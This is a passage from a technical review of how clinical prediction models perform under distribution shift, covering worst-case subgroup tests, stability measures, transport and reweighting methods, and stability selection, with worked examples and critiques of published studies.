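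In cohort A, the model's expected squared-error loss is 0.09 for low-risk people and 0.24 for high-risk people. If the mix of risk groups can change and f is one third, the worst subgroup contains everyone at high risk. High-risk people make up 60% of this subgroup, the same share as in cohort B, and the subgroup's average loss is 0.18. The model's actual loss in B is higher, at 0.212, because B's low-risk people also have a higher event rate than A's.

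The search could have accounted for this if A's records had included smoking. In the earlier example, the event rate was higher because B's low-risk group had a larger share of smokers. The expected loss in that group is 0.25 for smokers and 0.05 for non-smokers. If smoking makes no difference in the high-risk group, the worst-case loss is 0.245 when the distributions of both risk group and smoking can change, which is at least as high as the loss in B. When only smoking can change, the worst-case loss is 0.184, which applies to populations with A's mix of risk groups.

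With many variables, Subbaswamy and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from W and Z. They then estimate a cut-off η(Z) such that, among people with the same Z, a share f have a predicted loss above it. If μ(W, Z) is the predicted loss, the worst-case loss is the average over the cohort of

η(Z) + max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0) / f

The method fits the second model and the cut-off on one part of the data, applies them to another, and uses the actual losses to correct errors in the predicted ones. Under certain conditions, this allows ordinary confidence intervals even when the second model is flexible and learns slowly.

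They tried the test on a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency patients. They held demographics and sepsis status fixed and let doctors' decisions to order a lab test vary. The first hospital ordered the lab test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, ordered it for 23%. When the worst subgroup contained 39% of the first hospital's patients, its ordering rate was also 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy in that subgroup was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

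This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the 39%. Accuracy is also a crude measure here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be about 98% accurate.

The subgroups may be more informative than the accuracy estimate. Test orders were less correlated with sepsis in the worst-performing subgroups. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely than at those that test selectively, a warning that a developer could put on the model's label.

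The test needs a lot of data when f is small, and the second model may underestimate large errors in rare groups, which would make the worst case look better than it is. The test also can't cover situations missing from the data. For example, emergency department records don't include some events that occur in intensive care.

### How small a shift would break the model

It is hard to know which subgroup size to choose. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by starting from the largest average loss the analyst would accept. They define a model's stability as the size of the smallest shift that pushes its average loss up to this limit, y. They measure the shift by KL divergence:

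stability = the smallest KL(Q‖P) among populations Q with average loss of at least y

P is the original population. Searching through every possible Q would be impractical, but the same number is the largest value, over all λ, of

λy − ln E[exp(λR)]

where R is a person's loss and E is the average over P. This requires a search over only one number, λ. The most damaging shift of that size multiplies the frequency of each kind of person by an amount proportional to exp(λR), so people with large losses become more common.

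Suppose the limit in the running example is an average loss of 0.18, and only the mix of risk groups can change. The model trained on A reaches this limit when the high-risk share rises from 20% to 60%, so its stability is the KL(B‖A) of 0.382 found earlier. A model that predicts 16% for everyone reaches the limit when the share rises to 42%, so its stability is 0.13. The two models differ far more in stability than in average loss in A, which is 0.120 for the first and 0.134 for the second.

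Namkoong and colleagues tested the idea on a US national health survey. They trained three models on low-income people surveyed in 2015, using 396 covariates to predict whether each person had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. They let the distribution of ten core variables change, including education, employment and the number of home visits by health professionals, and set the error rate limit at 44%.

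| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (many decision trees, each correcting earlier ones) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

LightGBM had the lowest test error but also the lowest stability. When Namkoong and colleagues applied the models to later survey years, up to 2018, its accuracy and AUC fell substantially, while those of the other two models did not. LightGBM had relied too heavily on home visits, whose distribution changed greatly after 2015. The 2015 test errors alone would have given an analyst no reason to avoid it.

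The stability scores identified the worst model but did not show how the models would compare in later years. Random forest's score was much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, yet random forest and logistic regression performed similarly. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. Including home visits among the ten changeable variables also helped the test.

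They report a similar result for a simulated queue with three types of job. A scheduling policy learned by a neural network had a slightly lower average cost than a simple rule, but the simple rule was more stable and held up better under five simulated distribution shifts.

A higher limit is harder to test because the result depends more on the few people with the largest losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimation method can avoid this for the kinds of loss distribution they study.

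### Target covariates without outcomes

A hospital that knows its own patients' covariates can estimate a model's loss on them before any outcomes are known, so it doesn't have to consider every possible shift. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) describes a method for this. It assumes that p(y|x) is the same in the source and target populations and that every kind of person in the target also occurs in the source.

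The analyst takes source records that played no part in training and weights each one by how much more likely such a person is to come from the target than from the source:

estimated target loss = (1/n) Σ w(x) L

w(x) = Pr(target | x) / Pr(source | x)

L is the model's loss on a source record, the sum is over all source test records, and n is the number of target records. The probabilities come from a membership model. With equal numbers of records from A and B, the weight is 0.5 for a low-risk person and 3 for a high-risk person. The estimated loss in B is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.24 = 0.18.

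The estimate is again below the true 0.212, because p(y|x) differs between A and B. If both hospitals had recorded smoking, the analyst could include it in the weights and would get 0.212, even though the model doesn't use smoking. Weighting on more covariates than the model uses can therefore improve the estimate.

Steingrimsson and colleagues checked the method in simulations that met both conditions. One model's mean squared error was 22.5 in the source and 45.8 in the target, and the weighted estimate was also 45.8. The estimate was equally good for a model that left out an important curved term. The method works even when the predictions are wrong, because it uses the model's actual errors. It still depends on good weights, and in these simulations the membership model had the correct form.

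*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several source studies. An average over studies may not describe any real population, because it depends on who happened to take part, so the paper instead estimates performance in a population the analyst names. Its preferred estimator combines the weights with a model of the outcome and is "doubly robust", meaning that in large samples it gives the right answer if either the weights or the outcome model is correct.

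One example is a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. It was built on half the data from one American screening trial, then tested on the other half and on a second trial. Covariates for the target population, all Americans who met the first trial's entry criteria, came from a national health survey.

| | Pooled trials | Estimated for the US target |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.69 |
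| Sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Specificity | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.082 |

The AUC barely differs, but at the same cut-off the model would wrongly flag 59% of people without lung cancer in the target population, compared with 33% in the trials. The survey participants had smoked for longer than the trial participants and were more likely to have diabetes or heart disease, so more of them would have a predicted risk above the cut-off. Anyone planning a national programme from the pooled trial results would greatly underestimate the number of false alarms. However, the estimates for the target population are uncertain because they rest on only 219 survey participants, and there were no outcomes to check them against.

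### When the risks may differ too

Without outcomes from the target, no analysis can confirm that p(y|x) is the same there. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, therefore estimate how the result would change if it differed. For a yes-or-no outcome, they multiply the odds of the event at every x by the same factor, e^η. When η is 0, the risks are the same in both populations, and when it is positive, they are higher in the target.

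Few people would have an opinion about η itself, but a hospital may have a rough idea of its overall event rate. For any assumed rate, the analyst can find the η that makes the target patients' average risk equal that rate, then calculate the model's loss at that η.

In the running example, A's risks give an event rate of 28% under B's mix. If the hospital considers anything from half to double this rate plausible, the estimated loss ranges from 0.14 to 0.29, which includes the true 0.212. If the hospital knows its rate is 32%, the odds factor is 1.24 and the estimate is 0.193. This is closer to the true loss than 0.18 but still too low, because even an exact event rate doesn't show which patients have the extra events. The method raises the risk in both groups, but in B only the low-risk group's risk has changed.

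Steingrimsson and colleagues applied the method to a study of heart surgery. The source population was patients who had surgery after declining to join a randomised trial, and the target population was trial participants assigned to surgery. In the source, 18.6% died within ten years. When the researchers varied the assumed death rate in the target from half to double this figure, the estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

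Much of this range comes from the different death rates rather than from the model. Predicting an 18.6% risk for every patient would give Brier scores from 0.09 to 0.27 over the same rates. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model would learn more by comparing it with a simple alternative like this at each assumed rate.

Data from several source studies allow a partial check of the assumptions. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest estimating the model's performance in the target separately from each study, choosing η for each one to match the target's known event rate. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, although this check can't identify which. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because all the studies could differ from the target in the same way.

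## Reweighting the training data towards another population

The weights used to estimate a model's loss in a target population can also help developers train a model for that population. Source records that resemble people in the target population count for more during training, and the rest count for less. Calculating the weights requires covariates from the target population but not outcomes.

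### Recovering the target loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the source population, Σ p(x) L(x), where p(x) is the share of people with covariates x and L(x) is their average loss. In the target, the shares are q(x). Multiplying each person's loss by the importance weight, q(x)/p(x), gives

Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(x) = Σ q(x) L(x)

The p(x) terms cancel, which leaves the average loss in the target.

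Reweighting cohort A to match B's mix again gives low-risk people a weight of 0.5 and high-risk people a weight of 3. In a sample of 1,000 people from A, the 800 at low risk count as 400 and the 200 at high risk count as 600.

Like the loss estimate described earlier, the derivation assumes that p(y|x) is the same in both populations and that every kind of person in the target also occurs in the source. The weights must also be correct.

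### Estimating the weights

The most direct approach is to estimate the target and source densities separately and divide the target density by the source density. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) calls this naive. With many covariates, both densities are hard to estimate, and a small error in a source density close to zero can produce a huge weight.

A membership model avoids this step because its odds that a record comes from the target are proportional to the record's importance weight. Multiplying these odds by the number of source records and dividing by the number of target records gives the weight. Ploddi and colleagues describe clinical methods that estimate these odds with penalised logistic regression or a random forest. A very accurate classifier can be a problem, because irrelevant differences such as drug codes may push almost every source weight towards zero.

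Moment matching chooses weights that make summaries of the source data, such as the average age, equal to those in the target. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that matching a limited number of summaries may not give the true weights, even with unlimited data. Suppose the source has equal numbers of people aged 50, 60 and 70, and everyone in the target is 60. The average ages already match, so leaving every weight at 1 satisfies the method. Kernel mean matching deals with this by using a kernel to compare whole distributions, as in the MMD. Other methods fit the ratio q(x)/p(x) directly, choosing the function that minimises a KL divergence or a squared error.

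### The cost in precision

Large weights make a model depend heavily on a few people. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits to Kish:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the 1,000 people from A, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9) = 500, so the weighted sample carries about as much information as 500 equally weighted people. If the source were the cohort with 95% at low risk and 5% at high risk, the weights would be about 0.42 and 12. The effective sample size would then be 136, because 50 people would have 60% of the total weight.

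*balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey data, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. That assumption fails in A, where the people with large weights also have less predictable outcomes. The weighted event rate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, which is what about 450 people drawn directly from the target would give. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) examines the formula's use in computer simulation methods and concludes that its derivation involves too many approximations for it to count as even a reasonable estimate. The effective sample size it gives is still a useful warning when it falls to a small fraction of the real sample size.

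Analysts often limit the largest weights. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine* trims weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles and describes this as the general recommendation. This trimming would change nothing in the 95/5 cohort, because 5% of people share the largest weight. Analysts can also raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting.

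The table compares these options for the 95/5 cohort when the target has B's mix and unchanged risks. The model leaves out risk group and gives everyone the same prediction, ideally 28%. The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and chance variation.

| Weights | Share at high risk after weighting | Effective sample size (of 1,000) | Average prediction | Typical error, 1,000 records (points) | Typical error, 100 records (points) |
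|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1,000 | 11.5% | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Square root | 22% | 624 | 16.6% | 11.5 | 12.6 |
| Capped at 5 | 38% | 298 | 21.5% | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Full | 60% | 136 | 28.0% | 4.2 | 13.2 |

The best amount of weighting depends on the sample size. With 1,000 records, full weighting is best. With 100, only five people are at high risk, and capping the weights gives a smaller error even though the prediction is too low on average. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) says that analysts commonly choose the power with a version of the Akaike information criterion, which penalises complexity, or with importance-weighted cross-validation. It argues that choosing a single power ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is needed.

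### Which models benefit

Weighting helps most when the model is misspecified, because such a model can't fit every group well, and the weights improve its fit for the groups that are more common in the target population. For example, if a model trained on cohort A gives everyone the same prediction, weighting changes that prediction from 16% to 28%, which is the correct average for cohort B's mix of groups if the risk within each group stays the same.

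If the model includes risk group, the weights don't change the estimated event rates of 10% and 40%, because everyone in a group has the same weight. These rates still come from 800 and 200 people, so the effective sample size of 500 is a poor measure of their precision.

Most models lie between these extremes. When a model has the correct form but must share information across many kinds of people, weighting usually makes its estimates noisier without correcting anything. This is consistent with the earlier result of Ge and colleagues for correctly specified models. They also prove that weighted maximum likelihood is the best method in certain worst cases of misspecification, provided the weights have an upper limit.

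Flexible models can be misspecified too. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* examines kernel ridge regression, which can fit many kinds of curve. If the true relation has a sudden jump and the model allows only smooth curves, training produces the best smooth approximation for the training population, so weighting is needed to get the best one for the target population. The paper also recounts an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting influenced a neural network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the two classes.

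A small sample can make even a flexible model behave as if it were misspecified. Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* with Bayesian additive regression trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees. They trained it on 200 records and varied how many came from the target's covariate distribution. Weighting increased the average error when half or a quarter of the records came from that distribution, and reduced it when none did. The relation between covariates and outcome was the same in both populations, which favours weighting.

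They then used the method to predict financial literacy scores for 3,976 students in Wallonia from the scores of 5,675 students in Flanders. Weighting barely changed the predictions. They interpret this as a sign of limited covariate shift, although the two regions differed significantly in mathematics scores, reading scores and socioeconomic status. A more likely explanation is that the model already predicted well from these variables, explaining about 73% of the variation in Flanders. No financial literacy scores existed for Wallonia, so the researchers could not check whether weighting made the predictions more accurate.

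### When the risks differ

In the real cohort B, 20% of low-risk people have the event. Weighting A's records can't reproduce this rate, because a weight that depends only on x cancels out among people with the same x. The 800 low-risk people in A count as 400, and the 80 of them who had the event count as 40, so the estimated rate is still 10%. After weighting, the model with risk group still has an ICI of 4 points and an AUC of 0.61 in B.

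Weighting does improve the model that makes one prediction for everyone, moving its prediction from 16% to 28%, closer to B's event rate of 32%. Better calibration after weighting is therefore not evidence that the weights have corrected for concept shift.

*Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that weighting by the odds from a membership model did not improve performance when models trained at one of four Boston hospitals were tested at the others. The models predicted readmission within 30 days from age, sex, race, diagnoses and length of stay. Without weighting, their F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.661 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.616 at the other hospitals.

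Concept shift is a likely reason. Each extra day in hospital was associated with about 2% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General Hospital, but about 1% higher odds at two of the other hospitals. An anxiety diagnosis was associated with lower odds at Massachusetts General and slightly higher odds at McLean Hospital. Some of these differences may come from fitting linear models to nonlinear relationships, since a random forest trained at McLean ranked Massachusetts General's patients almost as well as Massachusetts General's own model did. The covariates were also weak predictors. At three of the hospitals, even the local model had an AUC no higher than 0.6.

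Weights can correct concept shift if they depend on the outcome as well as the covariates. To make A fully match B, low-risk people would need a weight of 1 if they had the event and 0.44 if they didn't, and everyone at high risk would need a weight of 3. Calculating these weights requires outcomes from B.

*Improving prediction models by incorporating external data with weights based on similarity* (Behrens, Farhadizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses the outcome in this way to supplement a hospital's few records with data from other hospitals. Its membership model includes the outcome among its inputs. The method also increases the weights of a whole external dataset if the membership model can't easily distinguish it from the local one. In simulations with 10 to 20 local records, the weighted model had an average error of 1.53, compared with 1.90 for local data alone and 1.68 for pooling everything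 without weights. The weighted model also matched or beat both alternatives at predicting radiotherapy doses at five cancer centres with 16 to 64 patients each.

But their weights couldn't make A match B, because the membership model is a logistic regression that adds separate contributions from the covariates and the outcome, so it can't represent a change in risk that affects only one group. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses changes in how covariates affect the outcome. A few local records may also not be enough to estimate the weights reliably.

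### Correcting case mix in a Swedish heart registry

A hospital with some outcomes from its current patients can pool them with its older records, discard the older records, or keep them with lower weights. Elayan and colleagues compared these options using records of 166,394 Swedish heart attack patients. Their logistic regressions used seven predictors, including age, kidney function and heart function, to predict cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge, which occurred in only 351 patients (0.21%).

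Target patients kept a weight of 1. Source patients got the importance weight from a membership model, with a maximum of 1. This cap prevents a source record from counting for more than a target record, but it also limits the correction. In the running example it would reduce the weight of 3 to 1, so the weighted source data would be 33% high-risk instead of 60%.

The researchers created case-mix shifts by dividing patients by age. In one design, source patients were over 75 and target patients were 75 or younger, so their ages did not overlap. In the other, source patients were 18 to 80 and target patients were 57 to 103. Each design had one version with 20,000 target patients, fewer than the minimum of 33,123 calculated with a sample-size formula, and another with many more.

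They judged the models mainly by the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme, usually because of overfitting. They used 200 bootstrap samples to correct for testing the models on patients whose data had also been used to train them.

| Ages in source and target | Target patients | Slope, weighted model | Slope, target data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping | 20,000 | 0.98 | Further from 1 |
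| Partly overlapping | 73,660 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| No overlap | 20,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| No overlap | 67,678 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Weighting helped when the ages overlapped and the target sample was small. With a large target sample of 20,000 patients, discarding the source data gave a slightly better slope. When the ages didn't overlap, the source weights were almost zero, so the weighted model was effectively trained on the target data alone. The pooled, unweighted model had the highest C-statistic in both versions with overlapping ages, so the target-only model with the better slope ranked patients slightly worse than the pooled model did.

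Elayan and colleagues also divided the patients by calendar year, with no deliberate shift. With 5,000 or 11,065 recent patients as the target, the weighted model had the best slope and C-statistic. They conclude that developers can use the method routinely without any loss of performance. Their results don't fully support this, since weighting gave a worse slope than target data alone in one design and a lower C-statistic than pooling in two.

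The differences are also uncertain. At the overall event rate, 20,000 patients would include about 42 cardiac arrests and 5,000 would include about 11, which is very few for a model with seven predictors. All the results come from one registry, and none come from a new population.

Elayan and colleagues calculate "effective sample size" as the sum of the weights, which can hide a loss of precision. The weights for moving A to B's mix add up to 1,000, the same as the original sample size, but Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 500. Elayan and colleagues also added a variable for whether each patient came from the source or the target population, because the event rate had changed over time. This corrects the average risk, but it can't correct a change that affects only some patients.

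### Weighting towards a published meta-analysis

Developers often don't know which hospitals will use their model, so they have no target records to match. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest weighting the training data towards a published meta-analysis, as a stand-in for the wider population of patients. They tested this on the liver-surgery cohorts described earlier. The method needs only the published mean and standard deviation of recurrence:

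1. Fit an ordinary model to the training cohort and predict each patient's five-year recurrence risk.
2. Sort the patients into eight strata by predicted risk, and calculate the share of patients in each.
3. Calculate the share of a normal distribution with the meta-analysis's mean and standard deviation that falls in each stratum.
4. Divide the meta-analysis share by the cohort's share. The result is the weight of every patient in that stratum.
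5. Train the final model with these weights.

Bertsimas and colleagues call this the concept weight. They also tried a joint weight, which is the concept weight multiplied by an estimated ratio of covariate densities. To estimate the ratio, they simulated patients from the published averages and variances, and assumed the covariates were related to each other as in the training cohort.

For patients who had surgery alone, at least one of the two kinds of weight improved the average calibration of models trained on three of the five cohorts when they were tested on the other cohorts. For patients who also had chemotherapy, the concept weight improved it for models trained on four of five. The reductions in ICI ranged from about 5% for the Graz chemotherapy cohort to more than 50% for the Yokohama one, and were largest where the unweighted models had been worst calibrated. The C-index hardly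 changed.

The researchers also pooled the external cohorts for each training cohort and compared the ICI with and without weighting. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired results gave p = 0.037, which is modest evidence. The p-value matches an exact test on ten pairs, one for each training cohort, but the pairs aren't independent because their external data overlap. Weighting also had two chances to succeed in the count of three out of five, since an improvement with either kind of weight counted. The results by training cohort average the two tree-based models and leave out Cox regression.

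Despite its name, the concept weight changes the case mix. Bertsimas and colleagues start from the ratio of p(y|x) in the wider population to p(y|x) in the training cohort. Between A and B, that ratio would be 20%/10% = 2 for low-risk people who had the event and 80%/90% = 0.89 for those who didn't. But the algorithm gives every patient in a stratum the same weight, whether or not the cancer returned. The stratum depends on predicted risk, which depends only on the covariates, so the weights leave p(y|x) unchanged.

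In the running example, suppose the wider population is B, where 40% of people have a 20% risk and 60% have a 40% risk. Suppose also that the developer uses these true risks instead of a normal distribution. With two strata divided at a risk of 30%, A's low-risk people get a weight of 0.5 and its high-risk people get a weight of 3. These are the ordinary covariate weights, and the estimated rate for low-risk people stays at 10%.

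Calibration could still improve for other reasons. Trees put patients with somewhat different risks in the same group, so changing the mix of patients within a group changes the group's prediction, as it does for the model with one prediction for everyone. The weights may also accidentally contain some information about outcomes. The algorithm uses the first model to predict risk for the same patients it was trained on, and an overfitted model will tend to give higher predictions to those whose cancer returned. In a high-risk cohort such as Yokohama's, reducing the weight of patients with high predictions would then reduce the weight of some recurrences, even among patients with similar covariates. Either effect could move the average prediction closer to the meta-analysis rate.

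Bertsimas and colleagues found that the concept weight tended to do better than the joint weight, and concluded that correcting concept shift alone is generally sufficient. Both weights depend only on the covariates, so the comparison can't support that conclusion. Their explanation for the joint weight's weaker results, that published covariate summaries are incomplete and noisy, is more convincing.

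The choice of meta-analysis also matters, because the one Bertsimas and colleagues used drew on four randomised trials, which may not represent ordinary patients. The method also requires an estimate of how much risk varies between patients, which a standard deviation of recurrence rates between trials would not provide. As with their rule for choosing a model, they don't compare the weighting with a simple shift in all the predictions, so it is hard to tell whether the weighting does more than improve the average prediction.

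## Stability selection and the search for predictors that hold across populations

Besides reweighting training records, developers can restrict which variables a model uses. A model with few predictors is easier to apply and check, and its developers may hope that it relies less on the peculiarities of one dataset. The evidence that it predicts better in a new population is much weaker.

### Why the lasso's choices are unstable

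The lasso is a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. For a numerical outcome, it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ (y − xβ)² + λ Σ |β|

The left-hand sum runs over the records and the right-hand sum over the variables. The penalty λ applies to every coefficient, so a variable stays in the model only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty on its coefficient. If two variables carry nearly the same information, one is enough, and chance differences in the sample determine which one is selected. Weak predictors near the cut-off also enter the model in some samples and not in others.

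Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, measured this instability in data on 144 breast cancer patients. The lasso selected four of 70 candidate genes. The researchers then simulated 500 new sets of outcomes for the same patients, using a model that contained only those four genes, and ran the lasso on each set with the same penalty. Although the four genes were the correct selection by construction, the lasso selected exactly those four in only three simulations (0.6%). It selected one of them, PRC1, in 78.4% of the simulations and another, QSCN6L1, in 48.6%.

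Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) point out in *A Stable Lasso* that the lasso may never separate a relevant variable from an irrelevant one that is highly correlated with it, even with more data. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors both raise the outcome, and an irrelevant third variable has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of both real predictors, which leaves part of each effect unexplained. The third variable is correlated with both unexplained parts, and because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1, any penalty weak enough to keep the two real predictors also keeps the third, however large the sample.

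### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed running the selection many times and keeping only the variables that it selects consistently:

1. Draw half of the records at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso, or another selection method, on this half and note which variables it selects.
3. Repeat with new random halves, about 100 times, and calculate the share of runs that selected each variable.
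4. Keep the variables whose share reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

If the analyst tries several penalties, each variable's score is its highest share at any of them.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin B2 production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so the shuffled genes could be related to the outcome only by chance. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the ordinary lasso included 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all unshuffled. When they also varied each gene's penalty at random, a method they call the randomised lasso, all six unshuffled genes ranked ahead of every shuffled one.

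The method also limits the number of mistakes. If there are p variables and each run selects q of them on average, then under certain assumptions

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With 1,000 variables, 20 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5.

The selection method is applied to both halves of each random split. If it is at least as good as guessing, it selects an irrelevant variable in a given half with a probability of at most 20/1,000, or 2%. The two halves contain different people, so the probability of selecting it in both is at most 0.04%. A variable selected in 90% of all halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. For an irrelevant variable, the expected share of such splits is at most 0.04%, so the probability that the share reaches 80% is at most 0.04/80, or 0.05%. With up to 1,000 irrelevant variables,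 this gives at most 0.5 false selections on average.

*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q, the number of variables selected per run, large enough to include every real predictor. But the upper limit on the expected number of false selections grows with the square of q, so raising q from 20 to 40 would increase that limit from 0.5 to 2.

The argument assumes that the records are independent draws from one distribution, that the selection method is no worse than guessing, and that the irrelevant variables are statistically interchangeable, so that each is equally likely to be selected. The last assumption is unrealistic for medical records, because some irrelevant variables are closely correlated with real predictors and others are not. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that this assumption is stronger than they would like, but report that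 the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

Shah and Samworth's version, in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), always uses both halves of each split, called complementary pairs. It counts errors differently, so it doesn't require interchangeable variables or a method that beats guessing. With the numbers above, it limits the average number of variables kept among those that a single run would select with a probability of 2% or less. An irrelevant variable that is strongly correlated with a real predictor may have a much higher selection probability, in which case the bound doesn't cover it.

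Correlated variables can also cause stability selection to miss real predictors. If two laboratory tests measure almost the same thing, the lasso may select each in about half of the subsamples, so neither reaches a selection threshold of 0.9. Nouraie and colleagues cite this vote-splitting as the reason stability selection doesn't fix the lasso's instability.

### Choosing the threshold and adding prior knowledge

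Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the exact threshold mattered little, but Hédou, Marić and colleagues (2024) found in *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl* that it could matter a great deal. When they used stability selection to predict COVID-19 severity from blood proteins, a threshold of 30% gave an AUC of 0.85, while a threshold of 50% selected no proteins and gave an AUC of 0.49.

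Their method, Stabl, chooses the threshold from the data. It adds artificial variables that have no relation to the outcome, either by shuffling real ones or by generating imitations with the same correlations, and runs the selection on real and artificial variables together. It then picks the threshold that minimises

(1 + artificial variables above the threshold) / (real variables above the threshold)

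Suppose 12 real and two artificial variables are selected in more than 40% of subsamples, eight real and no artificial ones in more than 60%, and four real and no artificial ones in more than 80%. For each threshold, Stabl adds one to the number of artificial variables and divides by the number of real ones, then chooses the threshold with the lowest ratio. The ratios here are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, so it would use 60%. Its guarantee against false selections holds only if the artificial variables behave like the irrelevant real ones.

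*Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities* (Nouraie, Smith and Muller, 2024) adds expert knowledge to stability selection by treating the expert's opinion as a number of imaginary subsamples. If 60 of 100 real subsamples select a variable, and the expert's opinion counts as another 100 subsamples, 90 of which select it, the estimated selection probability is 150/200 = 75%. The calculation treats the real subsamples as independent, although they all come from the same records, so an analyst could make the estimate look more certain just by drawing more subsamples.

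### Stable in one cohort, useless in the next

None of these methods can detect a change of population. Hédou and colleagues write that subsampling "mimics the availability of multiple random cohorts", but this is true only of cohorts from the same population. Although random halves of one hospital's records differ by chance, they share the hospital's referral rules, drug codes and testing habits, which may not be the same at another hospital.

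Suppose the hospitals in the running example also record whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test. In cohort A, doctors order it for 50% of the people who go on to have the event and 10% of everyone else. In cohort B, they order it for 50% of all patients, regardless of risk.

| | Event rate in A | Event rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test ordered | 49% | 32% |
| Blood test not ordered | 10% | 32% |
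| High-risk group | 40% | 40% |
| Low-risk group | 10% | 20% |

In a random half of 1,000 people from A, the event rates of tested and untested people would differ by about 39 points, with a standard error of about 6, so the test order would have a selection frequency close to 100%. In B, the test order has no relation to the outcome. A model trained on A using only the test order would have an AUC of 0.70 in A and 0.50 in B, and its ICI in B would be about 20 points. Collecting more records from A would only make the selection more certain.

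### Looking for relations that hold in several cohorts

An analyst with records from several populations can check whether a predictor's relation to the outcome changes between them. De Jong and colleagues' procedure, described earlier, does this indirectly by choosing predictors that make a model's errors more even across cohorts. Other methods test the relation directly, and causal reasoning motivates many of them. *Causal Regularization* (2019) describes a growing belief that models have to be causal to generalise across domains. If a model includes all the direct causes of the outcome, and those causes act in the same way everywhere, then p(y|x) stays the same even when the causes become more or less common. A test order's relation to the outcome can change between populations because the order reflects how doctors react to early signs of the event.

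Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016. For every possible set of variables, the method tests whether the relation between that set and the outcome is the same in all cohorts. It then keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes. If the tests have a 5% error rate and the method's assumptions hold, there is at least a 95% chance that all the variables it keeps are direct causes.

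With plenty of data from A and B, risk group alone would fail the test, because low-risk people have different event rates in the two cohorts. Any set that includes the test order would also fail. If smoking explains the difference, as suggested earlier, and has no effect in the high-risk group, the set of risk group and smoking passes, and the method keeps both variables. If nobody recorded smoking, no set passes and the method returns nothing, which is a useful warning but leaves the hospital without a model.

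The guarantee holds only if the data include the direct causes and the cohorts do not differ in anything else that affects the outcome, such as how doctors define it. The cohorts must also differ enough to be informative. If they are nearly identical, even an empty set of variables passes, and the method selects no variables.

Passing the test is weak evidence of stability when samples are small. With 100 people from each cohort, about 80 from A and 40 from B would be low-risk. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference between event rates of 10% and 20% only about three times in ten.

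Stabilised regression has a different goal. It aims to predict well in new populations, so it can keep a variable that doesn't cause the outcome, provided that the variable's relation to the outcome is the same in all the cohorts. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *StableMate*, summarise the procedure, which Pfister and colleagues published in 2021:

1. Fit a regression on every possible set of predictors.
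2. Discard the sets whose fitted relation differs between cohorts, using a test for equal coefficients or a resampling method.
3. Among the remaining sets, keep those that predict best.
4. Average the predictions of the models fitted on those sets.

This can still select a variable as fragile as the test order. If every training cohort came from hospitals with A's testing habits, the variable would pass, and the model would fail at a hospital with B's habits.

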